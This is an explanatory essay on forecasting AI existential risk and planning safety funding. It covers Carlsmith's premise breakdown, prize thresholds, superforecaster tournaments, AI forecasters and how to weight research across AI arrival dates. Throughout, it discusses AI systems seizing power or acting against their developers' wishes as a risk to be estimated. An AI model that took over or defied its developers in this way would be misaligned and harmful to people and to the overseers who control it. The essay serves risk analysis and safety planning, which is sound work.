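Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but each one must be estimated as if the earlier premises had come true, which is hard to imagine properly. Suppose three premises each have a 50% chance overall, and all depend on whether AI is hard to control. Each has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Multiplying the three overall chances gives 12.5%. But if the first premise has come true, AI is probably hard to control, so the second has an 82% chance. If both have come true, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is therefore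 36%.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. His example is the claim that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery. Stating this as one premise would only hide how unlikely it is. He thought a good breakdown should make any shared cause, such as the difficulty of control, a separate premise. He also tried a three-premise version and again got about 5%, but this was a weak check because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent.

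Which outcome a forecaster breaks down matters as much as the number of steps. Soares imagined a forecaster who lists what humanity needs in order to survive: enough time (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. None of these figures looks extreme, yet together they imply a risk 15 times Carlsmith's. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related error, in which people list many alternative routes to an event, slightly overestimate the probability of each and get a total that is much too high.

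The superforecasters provide some evidence of the bias. Their median estimate of the chance that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Some of that gap may come from using medians. If three people assign two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 50% and 50%, the product of the medians is 25%, but the median of each person's product is 9%.

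The bias also makes agreement between estimates weaker evidence that they are correct. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later corrected to about 4%. Soares would expect two moderate people to get similar answers from the same six premises, even if they worked independently.

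### Thresholds with prizes attached

The Future Fund (2022), a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. It published its probability estimates at the time and set thresholds for them. If an analysis moved an estimate past a threshold, the fund would change its spending and pay the author $500,000. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work.

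| Proposition | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of about 8% if the first premise is true, close to the fund's lower threshold. His later estimate implies more than 15%, assuming he still gave the first premise a 65% probability. The definitions differ slightly, but one careful researcher's estimate had moved across much of the lower half of the fund's range in about a year.

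Lowering the first estimate to the 7% threshold would roughly halve the expected benefit of work to prevent a loss of control. That should change a funder's spending only if other projects were already at least half as good, so the fund apparently thought its options were fairly close. Rough estimates are least reliable for choosing between close options, as with the trustees' choice between wheat and the solar storm.

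Raising the estimate from 15% to 35% takes evidence about three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That is not a lot of evidence, but nobody can measure the ratio, so an entrant had to persuade the fund's judges. Readers complained that the rules offered no prize for showing that the fund was working on the wrong part of the problem. Another objection was that the estimate depended on the fund's own response, because if a high probability led it to spend more on safety, the probability should fall. The fund could have avoided this by asking for the risk at a stated level of spending.

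FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund closed. Later that month, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) announced a successor contest. It accepted work published since 23 September, so that people who had started essays for the Future Fund could still enter them. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered six prizes totaling $225,000. Each was a fixed amount, from $25,000 to $50,000, and did not increase with the change in a probability.

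According to Open Philanthropy, the judges' initial credences in AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, which match the two thresholds the Future Fund had set for that question. Their credences in catastrophe given AGI by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%. One judge could therefore already hold a view that the Future Fund would have paid $500,000 to be convinced of, while another held the opposite view. A funder whose judges disagree this much has no single probability to put into a spending rule.

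The contest received 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect advanced AI, whether safe or dangerous, within 30 years. The prizes show which arguments the judges found valuable, but not whether any grants changed as a result.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

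A foundation can spend its own money on the basis of a guess, but a government that uses the same guess to restrict what companies may build has to justify itself to people who reject it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of the usual ways of justifying a probability works for AI existential risk.

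AI catastrophe has no agreed reference class, the set of similar past events that an insurer would count to estimate a risk. Comparing AI with earlier technologies suggests a very low risk, while comparing it with a more capable species arriving on an island suggests a high one. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand orbits, and Rasmussen's team could calculate how often reactors would melt down because they had failure records for pumps and valves. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems would come to seize power. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and forecasters can't demonstrate their skill at judging events this rare.

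Some people who consider the risk very high agree with much of this. In lectures published with Wiblin in 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, accepts that there is no quantitative model or reference class and that any figure is subjective. He still puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

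The usual reply is that a government, like the foundation's trustees, bets on some probability whatever it does. Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and remove a tenth of the risk, and the government values preventing a catastrophe at $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. The rule is worth having if the risk is above

$20 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.2%.

A government that rejects the rule because nobody knows the risk is acting as if the risk were too low to justify the rule's cost. If the rule would cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to be at least 10% to justify it.

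A critic can answer that the figure of a tenth is as speculative as the risk. The rule might even increase the danger, for example by driving developers to countries with weaker laws. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible, much as the Colorado River's planners looked for strategies that worked in many futures. This approach is sensible for measures such as better security at hospitals and power stations, which would also protect them against human attackers. But it effectively treats the risk as zero when a measure would be useful only against an AI takeover.

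Their argument is strongest against expensive restrictions that depend on a particular number. Carlsmith's 5% and his later figure lead to different decisions on the $1 trillion rule, and nobody can show which figure is right. Almost all the published estimates lead to the same decision on the $20 billion rule, and someone who believes the evidence supports only a range of credences could also support that rule if the whole range is above 0.2%.

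### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to find out whether argument could make these estimates converge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, first alone and then in teams, where they discussed and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

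These were the median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

| By | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

Months of discussion left most of this gap in place. The two groups may have weighed the same arguments differently, which is hard to resolve by talking. A simpler explanation is that they didn't argue much. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's article about the superforecasters wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters there did not study the arguments in any depth. One person's memory of one subgroup is limited evidence, but it is a good reason not to treat the tournament as proof that argument can't help.

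Carlsmith changed his estimate only slightly after reading the superforecasters' reviews, because he found few of their arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He accepted that he had to change it somewhat, since he would have become more confident if their numbers had been high. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" and gave the institute $75,000.

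Waiting won't settle the disagreement if no AI catastrophe happens by 2100. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 98% chance and the experts gave it 88%. After 78 years, someone who began with equal trust in the two groups should have raised their trust in the superforecasters only from 50% to 53%.

### What short-term accuracy shows

The tournament also included shorter-term questions. On 38 that resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. These scores are no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk.

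Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a later set of forecasts and did find a difference between groups. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI systems had reached 94% by September.

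Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The misses in Todd's list may also be weaker evidence against forecasters than they appear, because if faster general progress caused most of them, they are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones.

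Even if the superforecasters were badly wrong about the speed of AI progress, correcting this would barely change their estimate of the risk. The correction would most directly affect the first premise in Carlsmith's table. Raising their probability for that premise from 80% to 100% increases their product from 0.2% to 0.26%, and raising Carlsmith's from 65% to 100% increases his from 5% to 8%. The two sides differ mainly over the fourth and fifth premises, and a mathematics score is very little evidence of whether a trillion-dollar accident would lead to the loss of human control.

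Speed has some indirect effect, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Soares would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070. The misses might also reveal a weakness in the superforecasters' usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts slightly. If that method fails for AI capabilities, it may fail for AI disasters too. But Todd found that he and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Someone who underestimates what AI can do may still be right about how slowly it changes the world, and the later premises depend on both AI's capabilities and the pace of that change.

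Short-term accuracy is therefore a good reason to listen to someone about next year's AI systems, but a weak reason to adopt their probability of catastrophe. It would be more useful to have forecasts of intermediate events, such as whether an AI system will, within three years, cause a billion dollars of damage by acting against its developer's wishes. People could check these forecasts, which also bear much more directly on the disputed premises.

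### Forecasts made by AI systems

Funders can now also ask AI systems for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. A previous update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the most likely date for parity at November 2026.

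The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for differences in the questions asked since then. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that same month that the very best human forecasters were still ahead and would stay ahead for about six more months. Some of the AI systems' success may also come from copying people's forecasts. On questions taken from prediction markets, where the current price is a public forecast, *The Copier Line* found that none of 527 entries was significantly more accurate than the price after correcting for the number of tests.

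Carlsmith's premises have no reliable market price to copy, and five of the six are conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. When the institute tested AI systems around 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are probably better, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much. Like people, AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress.

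A government choosing a policy needs to forecast what the policy would cause, which is even harder. Strict AI laws might coincide with a higher risk of catastrophe only because governments pass them after frightening accidents. An accurate conditional forecast would then make the laws look harmful even if they helped. Researchers are testing whether AI systems can distinguish correlation from causation in Freeciv, a strategy game in which the researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

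AI forecasters could already help with the dispute over Carlsmith's format, because they are easy to question repeatedly. A funder could ask one system for the risk directly, then ask it for the probabilities of the premises with the argument split into three, six and twelve, starting a new session each time so that it doesn't adjust its answers to match. If the product of the probabilities kept falling as the number of premises rose, the funder would know that the format was affecting that system's answers, but not which answer was right.

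## Dividing research between early and late arrival dates

A funder who accepts somebody's forecast for advanced AI still has to choose a date to plan for. A programme that trains new researchers for six years is too late if AI arrives in two, and a project built around today's AI systems may be obsolete if it arrives in twenty. The most likely date isn't always the one to plan for, because the same work can do far more good on one date than on another. For planning, each date deserves a weight of

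weight = probability × leverage,

where leverage is the good that a unit of work does if that scenario turns out to be the real one. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and a 60% chance of arriving late, but a year of work would do four times as much good in the early case. The early date then has a weight of 0.8 and the late one 0.6, although the late one is three times as likely.

### When work on a distant danger is worth most

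Leverage depends partly on when people do the work. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one main reason to delay, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making AI safer may later learn that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately rather than later.

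Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. The sooner people discover that a field is heading in the wrong direction, the more effort they save, and a degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end. The effect is strongest for growth. Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later, and guessed that using labour for growth or better direction could produce ten times as much value. He was least sure about research that has to happen in sequence, because he didn't know how many years ahead it needs to begin.

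He therefore recommended spending a decade mostly on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, then doing more specific research in the decades after that. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was real or make the subject academically respectable.

This advice depended on a long wait for roughly human-level AI. Ord used an expert survey with a median date of 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. A shorter wait weakens both parts of his argument and favours starting specific research sooner. At 4% a year, money more than triples in 30 years but grows by only about half in ten. Researchers can also see a danger ten years away more clearly than one 30 years away, so they are less likely to waste their work.

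### Planning for the whole range

Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, giving a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% chance that it would arrive 3 to 100 years from then. By "transformative" he loosely meant AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the rate of scientific progress.

He warned against planning only for the most likely period. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied a 28% chance that AI matching top experts at nearly everything would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Someone who prepared only for the next term would therefore have about a two-thirds chance of preparing for the wrong period.

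Ord had once thought it was too late to write another book about these risks. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, with about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best project needs five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI. *Enough about AI timelines* criticizes people for treating the median date as a deadline and dropping projects that would peak in 2029 for quicker but worse ones.

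A planner can also go wrong by trying to avoid regret. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, lists this among common mistakes. An author whose book comes out too late will feel foolish, but that happens in only one case in five.

Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival of AI. He thinks people who already work on AI safety prepare for it heavily, and may even be betting on it. A commenter on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* disagreed, saying that much research on problems other than controlling AI never addresses how to solve them if AI comes soon. Neither had a count of how much work the field aims at each date, and Ord admitted that the full portfolio was hard to know.

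### Three dates for automated AI research

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor compared leverage on different dates in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They imagined that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work to stop AI systems from taking over, they define leverage as

leverage = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover.

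People who favour planning for early dates usually argue that each researcher can reduce the risk more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk is probably higher. But a later arrival gives the field more time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor cite past growth of 10% to 25% a year in the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work. At those rates, the community's resources would grow to between two and six times their size from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035. Progress after AI automates research would probably also be slower if AI arrives later, which would leave more time to react.

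They then estimated the value of the future, which the usual argument leaves out. They broke it into four conditions for a nearly ideal future and gave each a probability, assuming that AI has not taken over and that the earlier conditions hold:

| Condition | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
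| No other catastrophe, such as a major war | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people start with good values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Product | 21%, 27%, 16% | 4.4%, 6.8%, 4.2% |

Taylor's estimate of the chance of a nearly ideal future is about five times MacAskill's for 2027, the early date, yet both rank 2035 above 2027 and 2045. They concluded that the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes automated by 2035 than if it does by 2027. An early date makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one makes it more likely that China will lead, which they expect would concentrate power more. They give 14% as the product of Taylor's inputs for 2045, but the inputs multiply to 16%. Correcting this cuts 2035's lead over 2045 from 93%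 to 75% in her version, but doesn't change the ranking.

Nearly all of the middle date's lead over the early one comes from the bottom two conditions. With only the top two, the middle date would be ahead by 4% in Taylor's version and 6% in MacAskill's. Taylor calls her figures for the bottom two "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last. Both accept that they might have ranked the early date first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their agreement is also weak evidence, because they used the same breakdown and Taylor's arguments influenced some of MacAskill's reasoning.

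Even so, MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to different groups. They think it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start immediately could reduce the risk at least 50% more if the early date is right than if the middle one is, which would outweigh the better future expected with the middle date. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because new projects need time to hire and train people. By 2035, funders might also be able to pay for AI workers in almost any number. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise them to plan for dates closer to 2035.

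For work that would improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups, they tentatively recommend planning for an arrival date of about 2045. The value of this work depends on the chance that there is no takeover, and they expect that chance to be higher if arrival is later. They couldn't tell whether the possible improvement itself would be larger or smaller by 2045.

### Finding where the order flips

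MacAskill and Taylor left the probabilities of the dates aside, so a reader has to supply them. Suppose a researcher gives the early date a 30% chance and the middle one 40%, and could reduce the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the early case or 1 point in the middle one:

| | Early date | Middle date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 30% | 40% |
| Risk reduction (percentage points) | 1.5 | 1 |
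| Relative value of the future | 1 | 1.4 |
| Weight | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Planning for the middle date comes out slightly ahead. If the middle date's probability stays at 40%, planning for the early date becomes the better choice once the early date's probability passes 37.3%. If every point added to the early date comes from the middle date, that threshold falls to 33.8%. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within four percentage points, so the calculation doesn't really settle the choice.

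The answer is much firmer for a funder who could reduce risk by only half a point by the early date, because that date would have to be 2.8 times as likely as the middle one to deserve priority.

Dividing the work makes the exact flipping point less important. Suppose each doubling of effort on a scenario reduces risk by the amount in the table, which is roughly how returns behave on problems of unknown difficulty. It is then best to divide effort in proportion to the weights, with about 45% for the early date and 55% for the middle one. Raising the probability of the early date from 30% to 37.3% increases its share of the effort only from 45% to 50%.

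Forecasters sometimes change their minds by more than this. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%, and described his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable". With the other figures in the table unchanged, moving the early probability from 15% to 30% raises the early share from 29% to 45%, which is a large change but wouldn't make a funder stop funding research for either date.

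The table also assumes that each project helps on only one date. Greenblatt argued in reply to Ord that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful later, while work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well. If the early project also removed 0.2 points of risk on the middle date, a fifth of what the other project removes on that date, its total would rise to 0.56 and the two projects would tie. This potential for transfer is probably the best argument for researchers to favour early dates, but it depends on the project. A safety test for one company's current model may transfer badly, but an engineer trained to design such tests will still be useful in 2035.

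Some work could also change the date. The commenter who disagreed with Ord wanted more effort to delay advanced AI, since a delay would give researchers longer to make it safe. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% on the early date and 90% on the middle one. Moving one percentage point of probability from the early date to the middle one is then worth

0.01 × (0.9 × 1.4 − 0.8 × 1) = 0.0046.

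The researcher's early project is worth 0.30 × 0.015, or 0.0045. A campaign that made an early arrival one percentage point less likely would therefore do as much good as the project. The 80% and 90% are invented, and nobody knows whether a campaign could achieve that reduction, but researchers who treat the arrival date as fixed won't consider such a campaign at all.

### When the decisions will be made

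In June 2026, Levin proposed in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* that planners should forecast when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. The two can be years apart. Greenblatt told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031. But he told Levin that only about 15% of the decisions, weighted by importance, would come before 2029, and 40% after 2036.

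Levin then multiplied each period's share by its leverage. He judged that work would do three times as much good before 2029 as in 2029–2036, because fewer people would be working on the problem and they could aim at companies and techniques they already knew. For work after 2036 he used a third. He took the multipliers from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving had conducted in 2024 on a slightly different question, and said they were "quite possibly" totally wrong. The last column shows what happens with multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds instead:

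| Period | Share of important decisions | After multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and ⅓ | After multipliers of 1.5, 1, 1 and ⅔ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

Levin's multipliers turn the least important period into the most important one. With the weaker multipliers, the four periods are almost equally important, and the last is slightly more important than the others. The case for concentrating on the next two years therefore depends mostly on the survey answers he borrowed.

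His example is a master's degree in public policy that would take all of 2027 and 2028 and make the student 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If the student treats a median date of late 2033 as a deadline, the two options tie, because five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven ordinary years. A simple calculation that weights the years by important decisions slightly favours the degree. The student is present for 15% + 25% + 20% = 60% of the decisions without the degree and 45% with it, and that 45% counts as 63% after the 40% boost. Once Levin's multipliers are included, going straight to work scores 87 and the degree scores 61.

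This result would hold even if the multiplier of 3 were much too high, because the degree isn't worthwhile if work before 2029 does more than 1.2 times as much good as work in the following eight years. But with Levin's multipliers, the degree would be worth taking if it at least doubled the student's effectiveness, which might be true for somebody who couldn't otherwise get a policy job.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date with a 30% chance that AI will have arrived by then. He doesn't calculate this figure, but lists arguments on both sides and judges those for early dates a little stronger. He calls the rule very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh their work across all dates. The resulting date also depends on the forecast. It is around the start of 2029 on the Kokotajlo forecast that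 Ord quoted, and around 2033 on Ord's own, which gives about a 20% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2038.

Two of Delaney's arguments show that the best date to plan for depends on how dangerous AI is, so people who agree on the timeline can still plan for different dates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI arrives early, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that it arrives later, with a 3% risk. About three-quarters of all catastrophes would then follow an early arrival, which is a reason to concentrate there. If the risks were instead 99% and 80%, then 98% of the cases in which people survive would follow a later arrival, and someone who thinks the early case is nearly hopeless may do more good by preparing for the later one.

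Delaney also thinks people with the same timeline should specialise. Staff at AI companies and in important government posts can act immediately, so they should concentrate on very early dates, and secondary-school students on later ones.

### What to postpone and what to start

The arrival date also matters if AI will soon speed up a project. Suppose a project needs four years of programming at today's speed, and AI doubles programming speed every year. A researcher who adopts each improvement would finish in about 1.9 years by starting now, or about 2.25 years from now by starting a year later. Starting now brings the result forward by only four months, so in most cases the researcher should spend the first year on something AI won't speed up. But if the result is meant to inform a decision two years from now, waiting would make it too late.

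The yearly doubling is an invented figure. METR's study of Anthropic suggested that faster programming doesn't speed up everything else, so the best projects to postpone are those that consist almost entirely of programming.

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should start some long research projects even if they have no hope of finishing them before AI arrives. AI systems could continue the work, and a half-developed research programme would give people something specific to ask them to do, so people would rely less on the systems' own judgement about what to study. He thinks this applies particularly to basic theory about how agents make decisions, because methods for inspecting or restraining current AI systems could be useful sooner anyway.

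Readers pointed out that someone has to direct AI systems to the unfinished work, and that the companies with the most computing power may prefer their own projects. They added that people have to be able to trust the AI that does the research, or at least check its results. One critic thought that an early arrival would still make long-range research ten times less useful.

Even with that discount, Nesov's argument matters when an early arrival is likely. Suppose a project needs ten years and there is a 90% chance that AI arrives first. If unfinished work is worthless, the project keeps 10% of its value. If AI can use the unfinished work to achieve a tenth of the full value, the project keeps 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, almost twice as much. At a 50% chance of early arrival, counting the unfinished work raises the figure only from 50% to 55%. Neither calculation shows that the project is better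 than shorter work the same researchers could do.

A question can wait if AI can help answer it before anybody has to act on the answer. If AI later makes research ten times as fast, a postponed year of work will take about five weeks. Some work can't be sped up like this. One of Nesov's readers gave the example of ageing research, where scientists have to follow the same people for years, so data they don't collect now will be missing however capable the AI is.

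Work that depends on relationships and careers also has to start years in advance, even when it is meant for a late arrival. Forethought gives the examples of building a community of AI safety researchers in China and supporting candidates for state or junior national offices, who could later rise to more influential ones. Both would probably help only if AI arrives late. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques can't wait either, because they are most valuable if AI arrives soon.

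### After the November forecasts

The AI 2027 forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In November 2026, that was just over a year away. Others expected a longer wait. In July, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. MacAskill and Taylor use a similar but not identical threshold, the full automation of AI research.

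Suppose a reader gives the early date a 50% chance and the middle date 30%. With the same risk reductions as before, the researcher's weights become 0.75 for the early date and 0.42 for the middle date, which strongly favors the early date. The funder, who could remove only half a point of risk for the early date, has weights of 0.25 and 0.42, which still favor the middle date. MacAskill and Taylor's different advice to researchers and funders therefore holds here too, although it wouldn't if the early date became almost certain.

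But as the early date approaches, leverage changes as well as probability. In January 2026 a researcher had almost two years to influence events by the end of 2027, but by November had only 13 months. If this cuts the early risk reduction from 1.5 points to less than 0.84, the middle date becomes the better target again, even with only a 30% chance. People who respond to a shorter forecast by working only on the early date may be accounting for its higher probability but not for the shorter time they have to act. The lost time may remove nearly all the leverage of someone who has yet to find a job, but very little of the leverage of someone who already works inside an AI company.

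Long projects also look worse than they did in March. If a five-year book counts for nothing once AI has arrived, a 50% chance of arrival before the end of 2027 leaves it with at most half its value, compared with the 80% that Ord calculated. It would have to be at least twice as good as a quick alternative. Ord says it isn't unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best, so some books would still be worth writing.

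The 30% to 50% advantage of the middle date, Levin's multipliers and Delaney's 30th percentile are still guesses, and the November forecasts provide no evidence for any of them. A funder could improve the estimate of early risk reduction fairly easily by asking every grantee what it would do with twice its budget over the next twelve months, since that reduction depends largely on how much useful work people could start and finish within a year. If most grantees can't name a project, the funder has a good reason to keep money for later dates, whichever forecast is right.
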